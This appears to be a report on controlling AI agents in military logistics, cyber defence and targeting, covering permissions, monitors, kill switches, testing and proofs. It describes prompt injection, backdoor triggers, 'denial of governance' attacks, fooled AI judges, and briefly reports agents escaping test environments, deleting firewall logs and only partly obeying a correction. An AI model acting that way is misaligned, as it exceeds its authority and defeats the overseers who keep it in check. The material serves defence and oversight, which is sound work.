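Suppose the brigade has to route a water truck well behind the front. The agent picks a bad route 5% of the time and the officer 2%. A battalion loses 40 hours of work if the route is bad, and one hour if the truck waits for the officer. The agent's extra errors would waste 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 hours on average, so the truck should wait for the officer. If the driver can turn back early, so that a bad route wastes only ten hours, the extra errors would waste 0.3 hours on average and the agent should decide.

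If the agent is more accurate than the officer, delegating the decision is better even when nobody is in a hurry. The agent could plausibly be more accurate at forecasting fuel use, because the brigade can compare thousands of forecasts with what its units burned. This is less plausible for judging whether a quiet village means an ambush.

The formula fails when an enemy can influence the agent's input, because the agent's usual error rate no longer applies. For those decisions, the brigade should ask whether it could accept the result of the worst order the agent could give. The brigade also should not use a formula to weigh soldiers' lives against an hour's delay.

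| Decision | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Time available | Can an enemy influence the input? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a truck to resend a garbled report | A wasted radio message | Nothing to reverse | Seconds | Yes | Agent |
| Forecast tomorrow's fuel use | A battalion runs short | Until the trucks load | Hours | Partly | Agent, unless the figure has changed by more than 20% |
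| Halt a convoy | Late fuel | Yes | Minutes | Yes | Agent or driver, then the officer within ten minutes |
| Send a convoy | Dead crews, lost fuel | Until it meets the enemy | Hours | Yes | Officer, after checking with an outside source |

The agent may halt a convoy but not send one, because a halt is easier to reverse. An enemy could still keep supplies from a battalion by causing repeated false halts, so the officer has to confirm or lift each halt quickly.

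### Enforcing the limits

Under least privilege, the planning agent may read fuel levels, road reports and weather, and write to a queue of proposals. It has no access to ammunition records, an email account or the key for signing orders, so it cannot misuse them even when it acts as a confused deputy.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent change files anywhere on its computers so that it can install updates. An insider with no special privileges asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both.

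Checking permissions once, when an agent starts, is not enough. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over part of a customer-support system and keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, wherever it comes from. In the brigade, the dispatch agent can make these checks because it is an ordinary program on a separate server and holds the signing key.

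1. The planning agent submits a plan to send six tankers by the southern road at 04:00.
2. The dispatch agent looks up the planning agent's authority, which lets it propose up to six tankers on either road until 05:00. The plan passes.
3. Every convoy needs an officer's approval. The dispatch agent finds one, but it contains the fingerprint of an earlier version that used the northern road. The fingerprints differ, so the dispatch agent refuses the plan.
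4. The officer reads the new version, calls a patrol near the southern road and approves the plan.
5. Just before signing the order, the dispatch agent checks that nobody has closed the road or cancelled the planning agent's authority, and that the night's total is still within the brigade's limit of ten tankers. It records the result in a log that the planning agent cannot change.

All of this happens outside the language model. A limit written into the planning agent's standing instructions, such as "never send more than six tankers", could be overridden by prompt injection. The dispatch agent only compares numbers and fingerprints, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. An intruder who controls its server could still rewrite the rules, which is a good reason to run the dispatch agent on a separate machine from the planning agent. The dispatch agent also cannot judge whether a plan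 is wise. Sending six tankers down the southern road satisfies every rule even if the enemy is waiting there and the patrol has missed it.

The six agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They propose approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this adds little protection if the agents share a model and its flaws.

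An approval rule also has to count the total across separate actions. If only convoys of more than three tankers need approval, an agent that sends six tankers one at a time never triggers the rule, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. Requiring approval for every tanker would close this gap but encourage people to approve requests out of habit.

### Authority that can only shrink

Agents often pass work to other agents. Each recipient should get no more authority than the sender has, and usually less.

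| Holder | May do | Tankers | Roads | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply officer | Read, propose, approve | 10 | Both | 06:00 |
| Planning agent | Read, propose | 6 | Both | 05:00 |
| Road-checking helper | Read | 0 | Northern | 04:30 |

Every entry in a row must stay within the limits set in the row above. If hostile text in a road report makes the helper request a convoy, the request fails even though the planning agent could have made it.

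In 2014, Google researchers published a way to enforce such limits with tokens called macaroons. A server issues a token with a code that it computes from the token's text and a secret key. To add a restriction, such as "northern road only", the holder feeds the code and the restriction into a one-way function and gets a new code. The holder then passes on the restricted token with the new code but not the old one. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way but cannot remove one, because that would require running the function backwards. When somebody presents the token, the server repeats the calculation from the secret key and checks that the codes match.

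The agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and to be recorded as part of a chain of delegations, and they want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. These rules limit each agent but not a group of agents. A planning agent with authority for six tankers could start ten helpers and give each of them authority for six, so the dispatch agent has to keep one running total of tankers for the whole group. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read fuel levels and another can send messages outside the brigade, hostile text that reaches both may cause them to leak the fuel levels.

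### Limits on reading

Classification rules deal with leaks of this kind. In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote a mathematical model of them for the US Air Force. Every document and program has a level, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. A program may read documents only at or below its own level ("no read up") and write to them only at or above it ("no write down"). Categories add a need-to-know restriction, so a program cleared for Secret logistics cannot read Secret intelligence.

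An officer cleared for secrets routinely writes unclassified letters, but Bell and LaPadula banned writing down because they assumed that the officer might be trustworthy while a program the officer runs is not. The same assumption suits agents exposed to prompt injection. The ban prevents a planning agent running at Secret from writing to an unclassified channel, however convincing the injected instructions are.

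The rule also blocks useful work. If the planning agent has read a Secret report on enemy positions, it cannot send "take the southern road" to the drivers' unclassified tablets. The brigade needs a trusted program that releases only a fixed form with a truck number, a road and a time. Even this form leaks a little information, because the enemy may infer from a sudden change of road that someone has spotted its ambush.

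Bell–LaPadula labels do not solve the aggregation problem, in which permitted pieces of information combine into something more secret. The AI system in the Broadcom executive's example, reported by MeriTalk, breaks no reading rule when it works out which units will soon be unready. Nobody can label every combination in advance. Ten datasets can form 2¹⁰ − 11 = 1,013 combinations of two or more, and what each reveals also depends on the question asked. US rules have long let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something new that meets the standard for secrecy, but an official has to notice the compilation first. An agent can produce one in seconds for someone who does not know it is sensitive.

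One remedy is to restrict which records an agent can combine. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described a "Chinese wall" rule for financial firms, under which an analyst who has read one company's files loses access to its competitors' files. The brigade could similarly bar an agent that has read maintenance records from reading deployment schedules. Two agents could still combine the two sets of records in a shared notebook, so each note has to record what its author had read. Giving agents less detail is simpler. The planning agent can do its job with each battalion's total fuel, without knowing which vehicles are broken.

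The Pentagon is also testing AI for labelling sensitive information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction". An AI reviewer could check far more reports for dangerous combinations of information than any official could. But it would have to read nearly everything, which would make it the largest aggregation of sensitive information and a valuable target for attackers.

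### Agents that defend networks

The argument for letting software act quickly and independently is most convincing in network defence, because an intruder can do a great deal of damage before a person reads the first alarm. In 2018 a NATO research group that included Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory published a reference architecture (a general design for others to build on) for autonomous cyber-defence agents. Each agent would run on the computer of a vehicle or drone. It would identify what was happening there, choose and carry out a response, cooperate with other agents and learn from the results.

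The group wanted people to be able to observe and direct the agent, but accepted that jamming or radio silence would often make them unreachable. The agent might then have to delete or quarantine software by itself. The design allows destructive actions only on the agent's own computer and under rules of engagement set beforehand. This boundary is sensible, although on a vehicle that computer may control the brakes. The group recognised that the risk of a wrong response had to be weighed against what the enemy's malware would do if the agent did nothing.

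Army Cyber Command is building agents for better-connected networks through Task Force Lexington, which it set up in April 2026 with about ten people. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that the team took about 45 days to train agents to reproduce human workflows, and that it avoided the leading commercial models partly to show that the Army could manage without them. By August, 17 teams that included agents were scanning the department's network every day. By October, the task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

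US Army Cyber Command assigns each agent a human operator's work role, and the agent must qualify for that role before it starts (TechRadar, *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*). Agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before they work on the real network. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October, a person still supervised all of the agents' work, and no agent had authority to accept operational risk.

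Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, told the October conference that none of the agents had "strayed". That is reassuring about closely supervised agents but weak evidence about what they would do alone. Supervision may also become harder to sustain. Eubank described an agent that did six months of an analyst's work in two days. If checking that work took even a tenth of the analyst's six months, a person would need more than two weeks to review it.

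Project Griffin goes further, towards agents that respond to attacks. In August, the Army asked companies for an Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON) that would read its many network sensors and order defensive actions. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the call was open for a week and drew 108 submissions. The Army announced two awards on 26 October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*.

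The winners were Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, and the pilot is worth $2.6 million in total. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Pugh also plans agents that lure attackers towards decoys to waste their computing resources, and automated exercises that test the Army's defences. He gave no dates for either.

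### Why most alarms are false

Pugh puts the success rate of Panoptic Junction, the Army's existing AI monitoring platform, at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. Suppose this means it detects 90% of malicious events. Suppose also, for illustration, that it raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events and that one event in 10,000 is malicious. A million events would then produce these results.

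| | Malicious events | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. Software that acted on every alarm would disrupt about 111 harmless activities for each attack it interrupted. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because 99% of the alarms would still be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real.

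Confirmation by a separate detector helps much more. If a second detector has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 81 of the 100 attacks and about 100 harmless events, so about 45% of their joint alarms are real. With three such detectors, the share rises to nearly 99%, but all three flag only 73 of the attacks. Detectors that share a sensor or a model would do worse.

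IRON's "confidence thresholds", which Army and Pentagon administrators can set and adjust, are a way to match the response to the evidence. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of responding to a false alarm and L the loss that a response to a real one prevents. Responding is worthwhile on average if q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, or

q > C / (C + L).

Suppose isolating a clerk's laptop loses one hour of work and stopping a real intrusion there saves 200 hours. Isolation is then justified if the alarm has more than a 1/201 (0.5%) chance of being real, so an alarm with a 0.9% chance is enough. If isolating a server that relays orders loses 100 hours for the same benefit, the threshold rises to 33%, and the software should wait for a second detector to confirm the alarm. However, the laptop threshold is calculated for one alarm at a time. If the software isolates thousands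 of laptops in a morning, the headquarters may have to stop work, and far more than an hour is then lost per isolation.

The software's reported confidence also has to be close to q. A detector may give an alarm a score of 0.9 because the event resembles past attacks, even though only one in a hundred alarms with that score is real. Administrators who treated the score as a probability would set the threshold almost a hundred times too low. They can correct this by comparing past scores with what investigators found, but the comparison goes out of date when attackers change their methods.

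### Stopping and undoing

IRON must also keep a complete record of its actions, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). It must let people reverse commands with an "undo" function and stop pending actions at the higher response levels with a "master kill switch" that works within seconds. IRON acts through existing security products such as Microsoft Defender, so part of the enforcement is outside the model. The agent can order only actions that those products support and that its account on them permits.

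If IRON issued 20 commands a second, a switch that took five seconds to stop it would let 100 through. A limit on commands per minute would therefore be a useful addition, and it would work even if nobody was watching. On a vehicle without a radio link, like those in NATO's design, nobody could press the switch, so the agent would need authority that expires automatically.

Undoing a command can restore a blocked account or connection, but it cannot deliver a warning that a unit missed while disconnected or recover a file that nobody backed up. It may also let a real intruder back in. An enemy with access could use the undo function to reverse a good defence, or the kill switch to stop one from starting, so the people who can use these functions need strong credentials. The audit record belongs on a machine that neither they nor the agents can alter.

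A record of an agent's decision will help investigators reconstruct an error if it includes the evidence the agent had as well as the command it gave, but it will not prevent the error. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies that many vulnerable agents would give attackers more targets. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

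### Caution and speed

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. One of the six, the National Security Agency, is part of the Department of War, which in June announced agents for battle management and targeting. Those tasks are sensitive and not low-risk. The department says commanders still make every decision, but this only partly meets the agencies' standard, because an agent needs access to highly sensitive data even to propose targets.

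Army cyber officials argue that caution is also risky. In April the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss a future crisis in which an adversary uses AI to attack its networks continuously and adapts faster than people can respond. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army article carried by EIN Presswire, quotes Eubank's summary, "Speed wins, scale decides". In October, MeriTalk (2026) quoted Pugh warning against letting "potential fears" hold back adoption, since attackers will use the technology regardless of American rules.

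Pugh and Eubank are most persuasive about actions such as blocking a suspicious connection, where an attack takes seconds and a mistaken response takes minutes to reverse. Waiting for a person may be the riskier choice in such cases, and the agencies' "low-risk" label is of little help because it does not account for the danger of doing nothing. This reasoning does not apply to targeting, because a strike on a fixed building can usually wait for a telephone call and cannot be undone. An adversary's use of agents does not show that they are reliable, and if they are easy to deceive, fielding them in a hurry helps the adversary.

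Eubank has not decided how much to delegate to agents. He said the open question is whether people are ready to let an agent take action. The command intends to start with responses on the Army's own part of the network.

### Tightening limits during an operation

Permissions that are reasonable at the start of an operation may be too generous an hour later. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring human control continuously and reducing an agent's freedom as control weakens. Sahoo's framework scores six things between 0 and 1:

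- whether the agent understands orders as the operator meant them
- whether corrections change its behaviour
- whether its beliefs match the operator's assessment
- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the operator received an update on its state
- what share of the agents in a group still respond and behave consistently

The lowest of the six becomes the Control Quality Score, so a good result on one measure cannot hide a bad result on another.

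| Control Quality Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself, and ask before anything else |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a fixed safe routine |

Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions. In a hypothetical mission, eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them treat the data as real. The commander orders them to ignore the target, but one acknowledges the order and shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The overall score falls to 0.58, so the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then makes that drone discard the conclusions it drew from the false data.

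The partly obedient drone shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of control. Measuring how the drone's behaviour changes is a better check. The allowance for irreversible actions, which Sahoo calls an irreversibility budget, guards against many small actions adding up to a serious one. Each action is scored from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for sending permission to release a weapon. When the total reaches the budget, the agent must ask for more. In the mission, each drone has a budget of 5, but the group's budget is 25 rather than the combined 40, so the drones cannot escape the limit by sharing out the work.

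The parts are not yet consistent with each other. Once an agent has spent just over 40% of its budget, its score on the budget measure falls below 0.6 and the budget is frozen, so it can never spend the rest. In the drone mission, the overall score recovers to 0.86 after the budget measure fell to 0.71. Spending cannot be reversed, so this could happen only if the commander enlarged the budget, which the scenario does not mention. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration and may overload operators.

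An enemy could also exploit the framework by feeding it false data that lowers the score, causing the safeguards to restrict healthy agents. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make the attack harder to calibrate, but an enemy who can lower the score far enough does not need to know the threshold.

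### Human judgement over force

For weapons, the main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

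The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. What counts as "appropriate" judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgement by switching on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes in an area with no civilian aircraft, then leaving each shot to the software. This flexibility is reasonable when a salvo of missiles leaves no time to approve each shot. It also makes the directive a weaker limit, because two officials can both read the text correctly and still disagree about what is appropriate.

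It leaves out much of what agents do. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not govern Project Griffin. It also does not cover the brigade's planning agent, which is not a weapon. Software that only proposes targets does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if a hurried commander accepts every proposal. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

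US targeting doctrine is already moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision, later obtained by Bloomberg, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval because a monitored action goes ahead even if the officer is asleep or distracted.

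A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, which cites Bloomberg. That put the deadline in early September, so anyone applying the 2023 version should check whether a newer one has replaced it.

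## What can testing and assurance cases prove about these systems?

Before officials approve an agent, they need reasons to believe that its limits will hold and that it will behave acceptably within them. Testers can run the agent a few hundred times, but in service it will meet situations that nobody tried and an enemy looking for its weaknesses. Somebody has to explain whether the test results still justify relying on the agent, and why.

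### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument linking evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Richard and colleagues divide it into three elements. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service. They worry most about cases with claims and evidence but no sound argument, because people can then mistake a large number of test results for assurance.

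In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed an assurance case for the Nimrod's safety, known as a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years.

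A short assurance case for the brigade's dispatch agent might start from the claim that the agent signs a convoy order only if an authorised officer has checked and approved that exact order. This claim depends on five steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses any plan without a matching approval | A proof, or tests of every rule | A mistake in the rules themselves |
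| The program on the server is the one the brigade tested | A signed copy, and attestation at start-up | A change made after start-up |
| No other program can use the signing key | A key locked in a security chip, and attempted break-ins by testers | An intruder who controls the server and asks the chip to sign |
| The lists of officers, limits and closed roads are current | Dated and signed lists, and tests with the radio link cut | Long jamming |
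| The officer whose credential approved the plan had checked it | A login card, and the officer's record on planted errors | Fatigue, or a false map |

The officer's check is the weakest step. The rest of the evidence concerns ordinary software, which is fairly predictable, but this step depends on the officer's attention and on what the officer can see. If the officer has caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%, and that range applies only to errors like the planted ones. On the night the enemy captured the bridge camera, the other four steps worked, but the tankers still left for a destroyed bridge.

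The brigade could make the case much stronger by claiming only that the agent signs nothing without an approval from an officer's credential. That claim depends on only the first four steps, for which the evidence can be very good, but it doesn't establish that anyone thought about the order.

### What a clean test record proves

An agent's task usually has many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If a process has 50 steps, each 99% reliable, and the steps fail independently, the whole process succeeds with probability

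0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

For the whole process to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than this calculation suggests, and one that builds on an early misreading does worse. Testers should therefore run the whole process instead of multiplying the scores for its parts.

Suppose the brigade gives the planning agent 300 randomly chosen supply problems and the agent makes no serious mistakes. If its true rate of serious mistakes is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is 4.9% when p is 1%, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a serious mistake, the upper bound at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

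| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 problems a night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2 nights |
| 300 | 1% | 15 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 410 years |

If the failure rate were at the 1% bound, an agent making 20 plans a night would make a serious mistake about every five nights. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

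The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Running 30 problems ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the agent always solves or always fails a given problem, the repeats add no information and the bound is 10%.

The bound is almost irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose somebody planted a trigger phrase in the model's training text, and the agent fails only on the one road report in a billion that contains it. Three hundred random reports will almost certainly miss the phrase, and the 1% bound is correct for random reports. But the enemy knows the phrase and sends it every time, so the failure rate during an attack is 100%. In the US AI Safety Institute's prompt-injection tests, new attacks did far better than old ones, which shows that the gap between failure rates in testing and under attack can be large even without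 a backdoor.

Testers can also hire a red team. If its attacks fail, the brigade learns that a break-in takes more effort or skill than the red team used. The brigade can't calculate a failure rate from this result, because nobody can sample at random from the attacks an enemy might invent.

The bound also no longer holds when the agent changes, because the 300 trials covered only one combination of model, instructions, tools and notes. The testers may have good reasons to expect a new combination to behave similarly, but they need separate evidence for those reasons.

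### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues asked how widely such problems affect military testing. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from defence ministries, test agencies and their advisers, and extracted 240 practices. These cover eight concerns, including security, safety and teamwork with people, at three stages: component tests, complete-system tests and monitoring in service. The team also interviewed a dozen specialists. From the descriptions of the practices, they identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

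| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent composes new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know in advance what inputs the system will get | The agent chooses what to look up |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | Tools and helper agents can join after approval |
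| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and the process is stable | Each step feeds the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Accumulated notes alter behaviour under the same version number |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | A component behaves in the full system as it did alone | It now reads text that other agents write |
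| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | The agent is hard to understand, changes in service and works fast |

The first assumption matters because testers cannot try everything. They normally divide inputs or actions into classes whose members should behave alike, then try one or two from each. In one of the study's command scenarios, an agent that allocates forces across a theatre of operations proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both actions reassign a unit, so a tester may put them in one class and try only the harmless one. The danger comes from the timing and purpose of a particular move, which a list of every unit and data source would not show.

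In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of warships, using radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. The agent decides which sources to query, so the map's completeness depends partly on the agent being tested, which makes experiments hard to interpret. If testers simulate bad weather and the agent responds by querying different sensors, they cannot easily tell whether the weather or the change of sensors made the map worse.

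The same agent carries its memory from one watch to the next. The relieving officer receives the agent's observations and inferences together and cannot tell them apart. Weeks after the test, the agent may behave differently because of what it has stored, but its version number is the same, so no rule requires a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid but remove the continuity between watches that the navy bought the agent for.

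This trade-off gives a buyer some choice, because agents differ in how much they weaken each assumption. The brigade could clear the planning agent's notes each morning, fix its list of tools and prevent it from starting helpers. The agent would be somewhat less useful, but last month's tests would be better evidence about tonight's plans. Richard and colleagues do not rank the assumptions or measure how much each restriction would help, which would be valuable work for a test range.

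The study infers weaknesses in test methods from the properties of agents. It did not include tests of any agents, so it cannot show how often a passed test misleads in practice. It used only public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and classified programmes may already have better methods. Test crews also do useful things that nobody writes down. The interviewees were found through the team's personal contacts, so the interviews provide context but are not a representative sample.

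### Ten narrower claims

According to Richard and colleagues, the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agent system is fit for command and control. They propose ten narrower claims about specifiability, stability and composability that might become supportable as methods mature. They leave out supervisability because testing it requires experiments with people, and because nobody can judge whether operators rely too much on an agent without a measured baseline for the agent's performance.

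| Narrower claim | How testers might support it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one role under stated conditions | Sample scenarios from those conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do | A way to describe a battlefield as fully as a road network |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Review each action as well as the result | Affordable and reliable reviewers |
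| Software checks serious actions against explicit rules first | Write the rules in a formal language and enforce them | Rules that capture a commander's intent |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeat the same task with everything else fixed | Good measures of local instability, which averages hide |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Use logs and replays, and alter one memory at a time | Records of where each memory came from |
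| Corrections reach every affected part in time | Test deletion, rollback and repair | Methods fast enough for an operation |
| Results for single agents still hold in the full system | Test the whole system with different arrangements of agents | An affordable way to cover the combinations |
| Testers can observe and probe messages between agents | Distort messages deliberately and use structured handovers | Mature tools |
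| Testers can trace a failure and follow its spread | Plant known faults | A check for messages that are plausible but wrong |
| Testers can detect unplanned group behaviour | Monitor how agents use tools and coordinate | Validated alarm thresholds |

The claim about a single role is the natural starting point. A maker of self-driving software can state that it works on dry motorways below a certain speed, then sample tests from those conditions. The brigade could similarly approve its planning agent for fuel convoys of up to six tankers on two named roads. But an enemy won't keep to those conditions, and can sometimes change them before the agent recognises the change.

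Reviewing every action is slow, so testers increasingly use another language model to judge the record. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Other studies found that a judge's verdict can change when testers reword its scoring guide without changing the meaning. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to find suspicious runs, but not relying on them for certification.

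Agents that test well separately may not do so when they work together. In an experiment that the study cites, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate misuse of two separate models, not a command system, but it shows why testers have to attack the assembled system. Ordinary performance is also hard to compare. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs, so chance could explain them.

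Many of the proposed methods come from recent research papers, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The list therefore helps buyers decide what to ask for more than it shows what suppliers can deliver.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It is unusually valuable for security because a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those an enemy chooses, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

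It is simple to prove that the dispatch agent never exceeds the brigade's nightly limit of ten tankers. The agent keeps a running total T, which starts at zero. When somebody requests a convoy of n tankers, the program signs only if T + n is at most 10, and then adds n to T. Suppose T is at most 10 before a request. If the program refuses, T does not change. If it signs, the new total is T + n, which the program has just checked is at most 10. So T can never exceed 10, whatever the sequence of requests.

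The proof is correct, but the program has a flaw. An attacker can request a convoy of −6 tankers. If T is 10, the new total is 4, so the program accepts the request, and the attacker can then send six more real tankers. Sixteen tankers have now left, although T has never exceeded 10. The engineers wanted to limit the number of tankers, but they proved a limit on T. They need a rule that each request's n is at least 1, and another that stops two requests from using the same total at the same time.

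DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. At the start, a red team easily took over a small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software on seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia had proved correct in 2009. A kernel is the core program that controls what other programs can reach. The engineers wrote other parts in languages that rule out common kinds of error. The red team then had the source code and six weeks to attack the new software, but could not take control.

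The engineers repeated the work on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time they gave the red team control of the part of its computer that handled the camera. The red team could not get from there to the flight controls, because the kernel kept the unproved parts of the software in separate compartments. The engineers did not need a proof of all the helicopter's software, which would have taken far too much work.

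The red team's failure is good evidence about what those attackers could do in those weeks, and the proof extends that assurance to attacks they didn't think of. But a proof depends on its assumptions, and the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose designers had proved important parts correct, and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from assumptions about the surrounding software or from errors in specifications and tools. None was in the communication protocols that the designers had proved correct.

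Proof also takes a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, although better tools have since reduced the work needed. The dispatch agent's checks are a good candidate for proof because they might take only a few hundred lines and their purpose can be described on one page.

The planning agent is a poor candidate for proof. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small neural networks. In 2017, for example, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that a 300-neuron network designed to prevent aircraft collisions would give the right advice in certain situations. A language model is vastly larger, and proving that a plan is sensible also requires a definition of "sensible" as exact as "no more than ten tankers". Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and recommend applying proofs to the limits around an agent rather than to its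 mission. The brigade can prove that the agent will send no more than ten tankers, but not that it will send them to the right place.

### Monitors and safe fallbacks

A runtime monitor watches a system while it works and intervenes when the system approaches a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an influential version called Simplex in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complicated controller runs the system while it stays within a safe region, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over if the system is about to leave that region. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

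American F-16 fighters use a similar idea to stop pilots from flying into the ground. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It entered service in 2014 and has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. The software doesn't need information about why the pilot failed to react, because the danger is measurable and pulling up is almost always better than crashing.

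The brigade could give its convoys a fallback of this kind. Before each trip, an officer chooses holding points, such as a walled yard held by friendly troops. If a convoy leaves its approved road or its position becomes doubtful, the monitor sends it to the nearest holding point. The monitor has to do this while a holding point is still within reach. A convoy that travels at 30 kilometres per hour and reports every five minutes covers 2.5 kilometres between reports, so a monitor that waits until the last safe turning may act too late.

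Rule checkers can do something similar for an agent's software. Richard and colleagues describe two-stage designs in which engineers first prove that a policy has certain properties, and software then compares every proposed action with the policy. The slow mathematical work is finished before the operation starts. They also describe contracts that require compliance only with a stated probability, because a language model may behave differently from one run to the next. Such contracts may suit an agent that writes reports, but they are poorly suited to limiting weapons, even at 99% compliance.

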